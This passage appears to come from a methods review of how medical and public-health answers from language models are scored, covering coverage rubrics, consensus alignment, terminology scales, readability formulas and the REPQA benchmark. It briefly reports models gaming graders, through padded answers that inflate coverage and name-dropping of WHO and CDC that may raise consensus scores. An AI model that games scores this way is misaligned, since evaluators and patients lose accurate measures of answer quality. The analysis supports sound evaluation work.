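To grade coverage, the evaluator turns each key information point into a yes-or-no criterion. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians wrote criteria that each describe one behaviour, and they counted no medical claim twice. They weighted each criterion by clinical importance, not by the number of words the point needs. They also matched the wording to the strength of the evidence, so a criterion shouldn't demand "diagnostic of" where the evidence supports only "suggestive of".

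The first two rows of this table adapt examples from the guidelines for K-QA, and the others are invented:

| Fault | Faulty criterion | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bundled points | Recommends several vaccines for Brazil, including typhoid and yellow fever | Write one criterion for each vaccine |
| Alternatives split apart | "Recommends an ACE inhibitor" and, separately, "Recommends an ARB" | Recommends one of these two blood-pressure drugs, but not both |
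| Trivial point | Says that warfarin is a medicine | Delete it |
| Point the question never asked for | Explains how to store warfarin | Delete it, unless leaving it out could cause harm |
| Duplicate | "Advises against ibuprofen" and "Says to avoid ibuprofen" | Keep one |
| Hindsight | Predicts the bleed that happened on day three | Recommends watching for bleeding |

When one criterion bundles several items, the grader has to guess how to score an answer that mentions only yellow fever. Splitting alternatives into separate criteria can be worse, because an answer that recommended taking both blood-pressure drugs together would meet both criteria while giving bad advice.

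Trivial points push scores up and closer together. If the evaluator added eight trivial points to the warfarin list and the answer covered them all, its score would rise from 6/8 (75%) to 14/16 (88%) with the bleeding warning still missing. Irrelevant points lower scores. An answer that covered all eight original points would fall from 100% to 67% if the evaluator added four irrelevant ones. *CLR-voyance* reports a few duplicates and hindsight criteria in its own machine-written rubrics.

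*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit that catches several of these faults. A model compares a draft rubric with the source text, adds any missing key facts, removes criteria that don't address the question and merges fragments of the same idea. It must keep distinct danger signs separate so that a grader can see which one an answer left out.

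Evaluators who reuse a general list of criteria need a way to skip the irrelevant ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google built RubricsTree, a collection of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for personal health advice, in which a model selects the criteria that fit each question. The selection is broader for emergencies. The resulting grades agreed with those of six experts at a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for an existing method that scored answers against general principles. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the selection step may explain only part of the higher agreement.

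### Why coverage rewards length

Adding a sentence to an answer can raise its coverage but never lower it. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) makes this explicit in its instructions to the judge. If the reference says that the patient has a fever, the judge must give full marks to an answer that says "fever and headache", even if the model invented the headache. This rule makes sense for a pure measure of completeness, but a model can exploit it by mentioning as much as possible.

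In K-QA, giving GPT-4 three worked examples roughly doubled the length of its answers and raised its coverage by ten percentage points. But Bard's answers were almost twice as long as those longer GPT-4 answers and covered less. In ExpertLongBench, a broader test cited by Jiang and colleagues, models covered more than two thirds of experts' checklist items on average, but coverage was only weakly related to accuracy.

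The problem gets worse when developers train models on such criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes only "My baby has a fever." A model trained to satisfy long lists of separate criteria replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two criteria physicians had written for the question. Another model, trained on criteria merged into a few broad groups, met both in 5,277 characters. Grouping discourages loose lists of facts by requiring related points together. But it deliberately bundles criteria, so it makes more sense for training a model than for finding out what an answer omitted.

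Coverage is usually paired with precision, the share of the answer's claims that are correct and useful for the question. Suppose the warfarin answer covers six of the eight points and makes eight claims, six of which are useful. Its coverage and precision are both 75%. A padded version covers all eight points but makes 40 claims, of which ten are useful, so its coverage is 100% and its precision 25%. Many evaluators combine the two in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The short answer gets 0.75 and the padded one 0.40, even though only the padded one includes advice on when the patient should get urgent help. This is a good reason to publish coverage of the essential points alongside any combined score.

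Pushing models towards brevity can also be dangerous. The first version of NOHARM measured restraint, the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than debatable. Across 177 models and combinations of models, those with more restraint tended to be less complete (correlation −0.69), and safety was highest at moderate levels of restraint. GPT-5 was already restrained, and its safety score improved when it was prompted to recommend more.

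The later version of NOHARM tested a penalty for answers longer than the longest expert reference, and the ranking of models hardly changed. This is weak evidence that padding doesn't affect rankings, because the prompt asked for about 200 words and left little room for it. Evaluators can limit padding by giving every model the same word limit and reporting the average length beside the coverage score. They can also add a criterion for relevance or adjust the final score for length, as OpenAI's HealthBench Professional does.

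### Whose list is it?

A list of key information points may include only what one expert thought of. A single physician wrote all the scenarios and reference answers for IatroBench, and the reference for the alprazolam case contains a ten-day schedule that no guideline validates. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common type of discrepancy. Notes are not answers to questions, and a concise note can properly leave things out, but the result is a reason not to treat what a clinician wrote as the complete truth.

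In an example from DeLucia and colleagues, a clinician and an LLM judge both rated an answer about exercise in pregnancy as incomplete, but for different reasons. The clinician noted that it lacked advice to avoid weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge listed missing warning signs and conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that can make exercise unsafe. Both criticisms are reasonable, and an evaluator who used only one would miss the other gap.

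The obvious remedy is to involve more experts. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* has a second clinician check each rubric for missing criteria and badly chosen weights. NOHARM goes further, using a broad set of actions and three independent raters. Their scores fell within a narrow range for 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate. This figure excludes actions of uncertain value, on which experts would be expected to disagree most.

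Another reply is that the disagreement matters less if only essential points count. Manes and colleagues leave nice-to-have statements out of the coverage score because choosing them may be somewhat arbitrary. *HealMed* (2026) gives full marks to an answer that lacks some of the reference answer's details, as long as the patient doesn't need them. But people and models also have to agree on what is essential. In Fox and colleagues' study, two models that graded the importance of facts without written rules had a kappa of only 0.177. With a written rubric, a different pair reached 0.662 on a larger set of facts. Part of the gain may come from the change of graders, but it still makes sense to define "essential" in writing before anyone sorts the points.

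An evaluator can also measure how much the list depends on its author by asking a second expert to answer a sample of the questions without seeing the list, then scoring those answers in the same way as the models'. This is worth doing because physicians got low scores on ClinConsensus, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. If the second expert covers 70% of the essential points, the evaluator should find out whether the other 30% are real omissions or one author's preferences before criticising a model that also scores 70%.

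## Scoring agreement with scientific consensus

Consensus alignment measures whether an answer agrees with the prevailing scientific view or current official guidance. It differs from accuracy because many health questions ask what someone should do, and facts alone don't settle that. An answer can contain only true statements, leave nothing out and still recommend something that most experts advise against.

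One example is the age at which women should start having mammograms. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of independent experts on screening and prevention, used to recommend routine mammograms from 50 and left earlier ones to individual choice. In 2024 it lowered the age to 40. The UK's National Health Service sends women their first invitation between 50 and 53. The answer "start at 50" therefore agrees with current UK guidance and with superseded US guidance, though it isn't true or false in itself. For women of 75 and over, the Task Force considers the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against screening, so it has no recommendation to score an answer against.

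Naming the authority and the date turns such a question into a factual one. "At what age did the Task Force recommend starting in 2025?" has one right answer, so an ordinary accuracy score is enough. PubHealthBench works roughly this way, with UK guidance as its answer key. But people who want advice rarely specify an authority, so the evaluator has to choose one. Otherwise, each grader will choose their own.

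### A three-way verdict and a ten-point scale

In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, clinicians could mark an answer as agreeing with scientific consensus, opposing it, or addressing a question on which experts had "no clear consensus".

The published results lose part of this advantage because they give only the share of answers that agreed with consensus, such as 61.9% for Flan-PaLM and 92.9% for clinicians. The remainder includes both answers that opposed consensus and answers to questions that had none. Flan-PaLM and the clinicians answered the same questions, and only 7.1% of the clinicians' answers didn't agree with consensus. If the lack of a consensus depends only on the question, it can account for at most that 7.1%, so at least 31.0% of Flan-PaLM's answers opposed consensus. This minimum is approximate, because different raters may have judged the same question differently,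 and they worked in three countries, where guidance can differ.

The paper adds that consensus changes over time and often exists only for topics that concern larger or more powerful groups. For patients outside those groups, "no consensus" may be the right rating fairly often.

Yan and colleagues use a scale instead. These are its levels in GlobalHealthAtlas:

| Score | The answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | contradicts established consensus, for example with pseudoscience |
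| 2 | gives dangerous advice |
| 3 | is "plausible but not the standard accepted view" |
| 4 | sounds like an opinion |
| 5 | agrees in general but is vague |
| 6 | uses outdated guidelines or terminology |
| 7–8 | reflects current standards, with no contradictions at 8 |
| 9–10 | embodies the consensus perfectly, with strict agreement with "implied CDC/WHO standards" at 10 |

The scale has no level for a question without a consensus. Suppose an 80-year-old woman asks whether she needs a mammogram. If the model replies that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, its answer could get a 4 for sounding like an opinion or a 5 for vagueness, while a confident "yes, every two years" might get a 7.

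An answer that gives outdated guidance scores 6, higher than one that vaguely agrees with current guidance. Some outdated advice is harmless, but doctors once commonly told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of sudden infant death. An answer that repeats this advice is outdated (6), dangerous (2) and contrary to consensus (1), and the scale has no rule for choosing among these scores.

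The grader also has no guideline to consult, because its instructions supply only the question, the reference answer and reasoning, and the model's output. It has to infer the consensus from the reference answer or recall it from training, and either source may be out of date.

### The salt question

An outdated reference answer can affect the scores, as in a GlobalHealthAtlas question about daily salt intake. The answer key gives a limit of 6 grams, but WHO's 2012 guideline sets it at about 5. The next option down is 4 grams, so no option matches WHO's limit.

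A WHO study group set an upper limit of 6 grams in 1990, and a later WHO report had lowered it to 5 grams by 2003. The key may therefore come from an old document. WHO's online repository keeps superseded reports alongside current ones.

A model that chooses 6 grams gets 10 for accuracy. A model that rejects all four options and gives WHO's 5-gram limit gets 0, as does a model that chooses 4 grams, the largest option within that limit.

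The consensus score can't fully correct this. If the grader applies the current limit, the outdated answer gets 6 for consensus and the current one can get 10. The outdated answer still leads 16 to 10 across the two dimensions, so its six-dimension average is one point higher if the other scores are equal. If the grader relies on the reference answer instead, the current answer scores lower on both dimensions.

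### The smoking question

GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking were asked for the most cost-effective way to help people quit smoking. The reference answer was nicotine replacement, but both models chose brief advice from a doctor over it. The grader gave both 0 for accuracy, but gave GLM-4.7 a 2 for consensus and Kimi a 6.

According to the grader's explanations, GLM-4.7 contradicted WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which recognise nicotine replacement as a cost-effective first-line treatment. Kimi's answer also conflicted with the reference, but the grader noted that Kimi "cites WHO and CDC guidelines" to support brief advice. GLM-4.7 also cited WHO's tobacco-control programme, though less prominently. The score of 6 doesn't fit the scale, since the explanation doesn't mention outdated guidance.

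It seems more likely that Kimi gained points by mentioning the right organisations than by chance, though chance may explain part of the difference. When Yan and colleagues had the grader score the same answers ten times, its scores varied by more than three points in under 4% of cases. One pair of answers can't establish the cause, but an evaluator could easily test it by adding "according to WHO and CDC guidelines" to a sample of wrong answers and grading them again.

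WHO's position is closer to the models' answer than to the answer key. Its 2024 treatment guideline recommends that health workers routinely give brief advice to tobacco users, and recommends nicotine replacement as one of several medicines. WHO's 2023 list of cost-effective "best buys" against chronic disease includes brief advice, telephone quit lines and mobile phone support. Drug treatment, including nicotine replacement, appears outside the best buys. Mobile phone support was also one of the four options, so the list doesn't identify a single correct answer.

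The quit rates in the reference reasoning, 7% for nicotine replacement and 3% for brief advice, support the same conclusion. If both figures mean extra quitters per 100 smokers, nicotine replacement is more cost-effective only if it costs less than 7/3, or about 2.3 times, as much per smoker as the advice. That seems unlikely because the advice takes a few minutes and a course of treatment usually lasts weeks. The item would make more sense as a question about which intervention raises quit rates most.

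The other six wrong answers that the team published show a different problem:

| Question and key | Models' answers | Accuracy | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country reported four tobacco indicators? Brazil | Chile; Argentina; Canada | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 7, 7 |
| Where do most boys use smokeless tobacco? Qatar | Pakistan, three times | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| What is the most cost-effective way to help smokers quit? Nicotine replacement | brief advice, twice | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

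The questions about Brazil and Qatar have nothing to do with scientific consensus, so a consensus score for them either repeats the accuracy score or adds noise. A score of 2 is supposed to mean dangerous advice, but naming the wrong country in a survey isn't advice. The grader needed a "not applicable" option.

### When authorities disagree

A score of 10 requires agreement with "CDC/WHO standards", as if the two bodies had one set of recommendations. For vaccines they no longer do. This table gives their positions as announced in 2025 and early 2026, along with those of two US medical societies, the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG):

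| Vaccine | CDC | WHO | Medical society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B at birth, if the mother tested negative | December 2025: parents decide with a doctor; without a birth dose, wait at least two months | all babies, within 24 hours | AAP: within 24 hours |
| COVID-19 in a healthy pregnancy | May 2025: recommendation dropped | recommended | ACOG: recommended |
| COVID-19 for healthy children of 6–23 months | May 2025: parents decide with a doctor | low priority; countries decide | AAP: recommended |
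| Rotavirus for infants | January 2026: parents decide with a doctor | in every national programme | AAP: recommended |

The CDC isn't always the only one to differ. On COVID-19 vaccines for healthy toddlers, WHO and the AAP also disagree.

The federal position kept changing in 2026. In January the CDC cut back the childhood vaccine schedule to resemble Denmark's. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked the changes in March, in a suit by the AAP and others. According to Techdirt, a news site that strongly opposes the policy, the health secretary had not followed the law on how agencies make such decisions. The administration appealed. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that in June President Trump signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and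 asking parents and doctors to space them out. A judge in California allowed a coalition of states to pursue a separate challenge, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

The March ruling affected which schedule was official, but it concerned procedure, not medical evidence. A grader who treats official guidance as the scientific consensus would have had to change the same answer's consensus score because of the ruling. When official guidance and scientific consensus diverge, agreement with each needs a separate score.

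Suppose an American mother who has tested negative for hepatitis B asks whether her newborn needs the vaccine. An answer that recommends it within 24 hours agrees with WHO and the AAP. An answer that she can decide with her doctor and wait two months agrees with the CDC's December recommendation. No answer can agree with both, so a grader should check three things:

- whether the answer gives the view of the bodies that the evaluator has chosen to represent scientific consensus
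- whether it correctly reports the federal recommendation in force on the day of the test
- whether it tells the mother that the authorities disagree

Several independent bodies that publish their evidence can reasonably represent scientific consensus. WHO and the AAP both support the hepatitis B birth dose, so an answer that advises waiting should lose points on this dimension even if it reports the federal position correctly. Families still need to know the federal position, partly because it can affect insurance coverage, which KFF's *Recent Changes in Federal Vaccine Recommendations* (2025) discusses.

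Countries can also recommend different things without disagreeing about the science. Techdirt cites a Danish official who pointed out that Denmark has free universal health care and fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against. A vaccine may therefore bring less benefit there than in the United States. A grader needs to know where a parent lives to score the advice, because the right advice in Copenhagen may be wrong in Chicago.

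### HealthBench in Japan

Local practice also affects rubrics that have no consensus score. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, examined how well HealthBench suits Japan. They had a language model, Gemini-2.5-flash, classify its conversations and the criteria for grading them:

| | Conversations | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable as they are | 4,106 (82.1%) | 1,956 (39.1%) |
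| Suitable with adjustments | 716 (14.3%) | 2,855 (57.1%) |
| Unsuitable | 133 (2.7%) | 189 (3.8%) |

Some mismatches are obvious. One conversation depends on billing rules for Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, and one criterion requires the answer to give a suicidal user a hotline number in the US or Russia.

Hisada and colleagues conclude that over 60% of the criteria need changes, but this is probably too high. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and many times more criteria, yet their counts of criteria add up to exactly 5,000. The classifier apparently judged each conversation's list of criteria as a whole, so one unsuitable criterion could put the entire list in the "adjustments" row. If every list had 12 criteria and mismatches occurred at random, about one unsuitable criterion in 13 would produce the 61%.

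No Japanese medical experts checked the classifications, and two of the published examples are unclear. In one, GPT-4.1 advised a person with diabetes to eat tofu and natto, and failed a criterion that lists tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. But that criterion also requires advice to eat more protein to feel full, which the answer didn't give. The other example concerns unsupervised use of clobetasol, a strong skin steroid. The classifier labelled the criterion inappropriate because clobetasol needs a prescription in Japan. It needs one in the United States too, so the criterion may be inappropriate everywhere, or the patient may already have had the drug.

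GPT-4.1 scored 0.446 on the Japanese version, compared with 0.479 on the original. The difference doesn't isolate the effect of local practice, because the team also machine-translated the conversations and graded Japanese answers against English criteria. The study is more useful for showing where to look for mismatches than for estimating how many there are. An evaluator who uses a rubric from another country should first check its drug names, phone numbers, insurance rules and screening ages.

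### Testing for old guidance and conflicting evidence

A low consensus score doesn't show whether a model repeated old guidance or made something up. The distinction is useful because supplying the current guideline may fix outdated answers more easily than invented ones. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* suggests that models may reflect past consensus because their training text stops at a certain date, though the team didn't often see this in Med-PaLM.

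In 2025, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes tested eight models on MedChangeQA, a set of 512 questions on which systematic reviews had changed their conclusions. All eight relied on outdated knowledge to some extent. Newer models will have been trained on more recent reviews, but guidance that changes after their training will cause the same problem.

An evaluator can build a small test set from guidelines that have changed. For each question, the evaluator records the old and current recommendations, then labels each answer as current, superseded or neither. The evaluator asks each question three ways: without a date, with today's date, and with the current guideline in the prompt. If the model gives the current answer only when the prompt includes the guideline, it probably hasn't learned the new guidance. If adding the date is enough, the model has learned the guidance but doesn't use it by default.

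To test how a model handles conflicting evidence, evaluators can give it summaries of two studies that disagree, such as a large randomized trial and a small survey, and ask what it recommends. They can then swap the order of the summaries and, in another version, swap which study supports the treatment. The model's recommendation should follow the stronger study each time. Some pairs should be evenly matched, so that the right answer is that the evidence is unsettled.

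### Whether agreement should earn points

On most questions, an answer deserves credit for agreeing with scientific consensus. A patient can't weigh dozens of trials of blood-pressure drugs, and a panel that has done so is more likely to be right than a model with an unusual argument. A widely used model could also give the same eccentric advice to many people.

Experts sometimes agree on advice that turns out to be wrong. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of babies at high risk of allergy to avoid giving them peanuts until the age of three. In 2015 a randomized trial found that eating peanuts from infancy cut peanut allergy in high-risk children by about 80%, and official advice reversed. An answer recommending early peanuts in 2005 would have deserved a low consensus score even though it was right. A consensus score is still useful, because most arguments against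 consensus fail and nobody in 2005 could have known that this one would succeed, but it shouldn't be treated as a measure of truth.

If the score rewards agreement and penalizes expressions of doubt, training on it will encourage models to sound certain and mention the WHO often. The smoking question suggests that doing so might raise their scores.

A well-argued minority view is harder to score. WHO's salt limit is a good test because it has serious critics. The PURE study, which covered more than 100,000 people in 17 countries, found in 2014 that deaths and heart disease were least common at 3 to 6 grams of sodium a day, or roughly 7.5 to 15 grams of salt. Other researchers objected that the study estimated each person's intake from a single urine sample, and that illness may have led some people to eat less salt. Here are four possible answers to someone who asks how much salt is safe:

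| Answer | Agrees with WHO? | Reports the disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay under 5 grams, as WHO recommends. | yes | no |
| Stay under 5 grams, as WHO recommends, though some researchers dispute this limit. | yes | yes |
| WHO recommends under 5 grams, but I find the evidence for a higher limit more convincing, for these reasons. | no | yes |
| Ten grams is fine. | no | no |

The third answer should get no credit for agreement but full credit for telling the reader what WHO recommends. The quality of its argument belongs in the reasoning score. A single consensus scale would probably give the third and fourth answers the same low score, even though only the third lets the reader make an informed choice.

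Disclosing disagreement with the consensus shouldn't excuse dangerous advice. An answer that accurately describes the consensus on insulin for type 1 diabetes and then argues for stopping insulin could kill someone. The evaluator should record that danger separately.

### How to specify the consensus

1. Decide whether the question has anything to do with consensus. If it asks for a survey result or a drug's chemical name, mark the dimension "not applicable".

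2. Name the authority. Choose a body that covers the reader's country and the type of question, and say which body takes over if it has no guidance. "CDC/WHO standards" isn't specific enough. If official guidance and the main scientific bodies disagree, record both.

3. Date it. Save a copy of the guidance with its publication date, and check for changes before each round of testing. Don't mark a model down for missing guidance that appeared after the test.

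4. Record the strength of the recommendation in the authority's own terms. An answer that turns "consider" into "you must" overstates the guidance even though it points the right way.

5. Record superseded advice and serious disagreement, so that graders can recognise both.

6. Allow "no consensus" as an entry, and describe what a good answer would then contain.

The record for each question can be short:

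| | Salt limit for adults | Mammogram for a US woman of 45 | Mammogram for a US woman of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | WHO | Preventive Services Task Force | Preventive Services Task Force |
| Date | 2012 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Recommendation | under 5 grams a day | every two years | none for or against |
| Strength | strong | grade B, the second highest | insufficient evidence |
| Superseded advice | 6 grams | individual choice before 50 | – |

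Graders need categories instead of a ten-point scale. Where guidance exists, an answer can agree with the current version, repeat a superseded one, or depart from the guidance, with or without telling the reader. Where none exists, an answer can admit that the question is open or claim a consensus that isn't there. The evaluator should publish the share of answers in each category. If a hospital learns only that 85% of answers agreed with consensus, it can't tell whether the other 15% repeated old guidelines, which giving the model an updated document might fix, or admitted that a question was open.

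## Scoring terminology, plain language and depth of explanation

An answer can follow current guidance and still mislead if it misuses a technical term. Several public-health terms are easy to confuse. Prevalence is how many people have a disease at a given time, and incidence is how many newly get it over a period. Efficacy is how well a vaccine works in a trial, where staff store it properly and remind people about the second dose. Effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary use.

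Suppose 500 people in a town of 100,000 have HIV at the start of the year. During the year, 20 more become infected and 5 of those with HIV die, so 515 have it at the end. Prevalence is then 515 per 100,000, and incidence is about 20 per 100,000 a year. An answer that gives the incidence as 515 makes HIV seem to spread about 26 times as fast as it does.

The next year, better prevention halves new infections to 10 and better treatment cuts deaths to 2. Prevalence rises to 523. An official who mistakes this figure for incidence will wrongly think prevention is failing.

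An accuracy grader should mark "an incidence of 515" wrong because the statement is false. But a grader who compares numbers with a reference answer will see that 515 matches and may dismiss the wrong term as loose wording, which lowers the score only slightly on the GlobalHealthAtlas accuracy scale.

Confusion between relative and absolute risk is even harder to catch with an accuracy score, because the misleading answer can be true. If a drug raises the risk of a blood clot from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the risk doubles in relative terms, but the absolute increase is only one case per 10,000 people. A patient who hears only that the drug "doubles the risk" may stop taking it even if they need it.

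### The GlobalHealthAtlas terminology scale

Yan and colleagues have a separate scale for terminology, which they call "terminology norms":

| Score | The answer's language |
|---|---|
| 1 | is lay or colloquial, such as "bad virus" |
| 2 | is imprecise, such as "strong test" for a test with high sensitivity |
| 3 | often mixes professional and casual terms |
| 4 | attempts a professional tone but often fails |
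| 5 | is generally correct but less dense than an expert's |
| 6 | is correct but lacks expert abbreviations |
| 7–8 | is professional throughout, with very few lay terms at 8 |
| 9 | could come from a leading research paper |
| 10 | shows flawless expert terminology |

Most of these levels measure how much technical language an answer contains. None clearly covers a technical term used with the wrong meaning, so an answer that confused incidence with prevalence in otherwise professional prose might get a 7. (The three wrong answers about smokeless tobacco got 6 or 7.)

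Here are four invented answers to a patient who asks how good a screening test is. The test detects 90% of people who have the disease. The last column is an estimate based on the scale's wording.

| Answer | Terms correct? | Suits the patient? | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test's sensitivity is 90%. | yes | no | 7 |
| The test finds 90 of every 100 people who have the disease. | uses none | yes | 1–3 |
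| The test's sensitivity is 90%, so a positive result is 90% likely to be right. | no | no | 7 |
| It's a strong test. | uses none | no | 2 |

The second answer is as precise as the first, and most patients would understand it. The scale would probably score it about the same as the vague fourth answer and well below the third, which is false. (If the disease is rare, most positive results may be wrong.)

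This conflicts with the usual aim of public communication. *Predicting Health Material Accessibility* reports a common recommendation that medical information for the public should be below a sixth-grade reading level (about age 11 in the US). A model that rewrote its answers for such readers could drop from 9 to 1 on terminology. That would lower its six-dimension average by 1.33 points (8/6), more than three times the gap between the two best models on GlobalHealthAtlas.

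The scale makes more sense for an answer meant for an epidemiologist. HealthBench's criteria for communication quality can suit either audience, because physicians write them for each conversation.

### What readability formulas compute

Evaluators who want plain language often measure it with a readability formula. The best known, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, uses only the length of sentences and words to estimate the US school grade needed to read a text:

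grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

For example, an answer might say, "Ibuprofen can cause bleeding in people who take warfarin. Ask your doctor before you use it." This advice has 16 words, 2 sentences and 25 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.39 × (16/2) + 11.8 × (25/16) − 15.59 = 5.97, or about sixth grade.

Changing "can" to "can't" and "before" to "after" would make the advice dangerous, but the number of syllables and the grade would stay the same. Shuffling the words within each sentence wouldn't change the grade either.

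The formula also doesn't measure whether readers know a word. *The readability of general practice websites*, a study of Scottish doctors' sites, points out that "gastric" and "tummy" score the same because each has two syllables. Telephone numbers count as difficult words, so adding a helpline number can make a page seem harder to read.

An explanation can make a text easier for readers without improving its score on readability formulas. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, describe a summary about acute respiratory distress syndrome that explains the condition as "a very serious lung disease". Readers gave the summary 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but most formulas put it at college level or higher.

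Across 60 summaries of scientific papers, Flesch–Kincaid grades had a correlation of only 0.16 with readers' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best of the eight formulas reached 0.37, and five language models used as judges reached 0.45 to 0.56. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) also reports that language models often do better than formulas, though applied researchers still mostly use formulas.

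Readers' ratings of a text don't show whether they understood it. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which readers rated human-written and machine-written summaries similarly but understood the machine-written ones less well. In its own study, 50 people without medical training each read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews, then three that a model had tailored to them, and answered questions about the content.

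Comprehension was higher with the tailored summaries. But before reading each one, people had asked a chatbot at least three questions about the research, so they may have learned from the conversation. They also always read the tailored summaries second. The study is therefore better evidence that comprehension tests are practical than that tailoring works. An evaluator could use the same kind of test on a sample of answers, with a few questions per answer and readers similar to the intended audience.

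### REPQA

*REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models answer public-health questions in plain language. The benchmark has 533 questions and reference answers from 27 online sources, which experts in nursing and public health reviewed. About 32% of the questions ask for facts, 30% for advice, 26% for reasons and 13% for definitions.

Each answer gets three scores:

- its Flesch–Kincaid grade, with a target of 6
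- the share of its words that appear in a list of 2,058 medical terms, with a target of zero
- its accuracy, which the team measures with a multiple-choice question

For the accuracy score, one language model generates a multiple-choice question from the reference answer. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, answers it using only the reply under test, and must respond "I do not know" if the reply lacks the information. The score therefore partly measures completeness. It also reflects what a language model can find in the reply, which may be more than a patient would find.

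The target of zero medical terms is too strict. People who ask about the types of diabetes need to learn their names.

The team asked 25 models to write at the target level. These are some of the results for the 159 or so questions that ask for advice:

| Model | Grade | Medical terms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.95 | 2.49% | 81.3% |
| o4-mini | 3.10 | 2.23% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.65 | 2.22% | 78.6% |
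| Gemma-3-12B | 3.29 | 1.11% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2.84 | 2.38% | 61.6% |

Qiu and colleagues say that models often wrote above the target level, but 15 of the 25 models wrote below grade 6 in all four categories. Writing below that level isn't necessarily a fault, since a sixth-grader can read a third-grade text, but it is a problem if the model left something out to keep the text simple. Qwen-2.5-32B may have done so, but o4-mini wrote almost as simply and its accuracy was within about one question of the best.

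The team also asked four models to write at four reading levels, up to college. The answers generally became harder to read as the requested level rose, but remained below the requested grades, especially at the higher levels. The models were also poor at identifying questions that called for a technical answer, such as "Explain the autoimmune pathology of Type 1 diabetes."

### Attempts to make answers simpler

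Qiu and colleagues tried four ways of making answers more readable, two of which only changed the prompt. One prompt asked for short, simple answers. The other also told the model to reason step by step, which made the text harder to read without meaningfully improving accuracy.

The other two methods used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question and training favours those with the highest reward. The reward was higher for answers close to grade 6 with few medical terms, and much lower for useless replies. One version, TA-GRPO, directed more of the penalty at the medical terms themselves. Here are the results for two small models on the advice questions:

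| Model and method | Grade | Medical terms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 7.64 | 4.10% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, simple prompt | 5.23 | 2.71% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TA-GRPO | 5.39 | 1.37% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 7.89 | 3.31% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, simple prompt | 3.57 | 2.32% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TA-GRPO | 5.29 | 0.90% | 75.5% |

The simple prompt didn't reduce Llama's accuracy but lowered Qwen's by almost 16 percentage points. TA-GRPO lowered both models' accuracy compared with their original answers, though Qwen was more accurate with it than with the prompt. Some loss isn't surprising, because the reward didn't depend on content, apart from the penalty for useless replies.

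In one example, a model trained with TA-GRPO answered a question about cholesterol drugs by naming statins and grouping the other classes together in a vague sentence. This made the answer easier to read but less useful to a patient who takes one of the other drugs.

*FactPICO* (2024) found a similar trade-off in plain-language summaries of medical evidence. GPT-4 and Llama-2 rephrased the originals in simpler words but added more false information than Alpaca, a weaker model. An evaluator who rewards simplicity should therefore also check the same answers for accuracy and completeness.

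### Separate scores for correct terms and suitability

Two scores would be better than the single terminology scale. The first is for correct use. The grader checks each technical term in the answer and counts those that have the wrong meaning in context. An answer with no technical terms loses no points. A misuse that makes a statement false should also count under accuracy.

The second score is for suitability, meaning whether the intended reader could understand the answer and act on it. The grader checks whether the answer explains unfamiliar terms and keeps the ones the reader will need, such as the name of a drug on a packet. A readability formula can flag answers with very long sentences, but it shouldn't determine the score.

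A grader can't judge whether an answer suits its reader without knowing who the reader is. GlobalHealthAtlas labels each question as academic, general knowledge or public awareness, but its grader's instructions don't include the label. Including it would help only a little, because the label describes the question, and a nurse and a patient can ask the same question. The labels are also inconsistent. For example, a question about how tuberculosis spreads is labeled general knowledge, while one about the definition of a "complete" smoking ban in a WHO treaty is labeled public awareness.

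A reading grade isn't enough either. In Chan and colleagues' study, 83% of participants were familiar with depression but only 6% with nephritis, a kidney disease, so the same person may need far more explanation on one topic than on another. Very simple text can also annoy people. *Information needs of people seeking fertility services in Canada* cites criticism of such material as "paternalistic". It also cites a suggestion to write one to three grades below the average reader's level.

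For each question, the evaluator should therefore record something like this:

| | Parent | District health officer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How well does the measles vaccine work? | How well does the measles vaccine work? |
| Purpose | decide whether to vaccinate a child | plan a vaccination campaign |
| Prior knowledge | has heard of measles, knows no statistics | knows basic epidemiology |
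| Terms to keep | MMR, the name on the vaccination record | effectiveness, coverage |
| Terms to explain | booster | none |
| Needs to know why? | no | no |

The grader and the model under test should both see the description of the reader. Otherwise, the score partly measures whether the model guessed the right audience.

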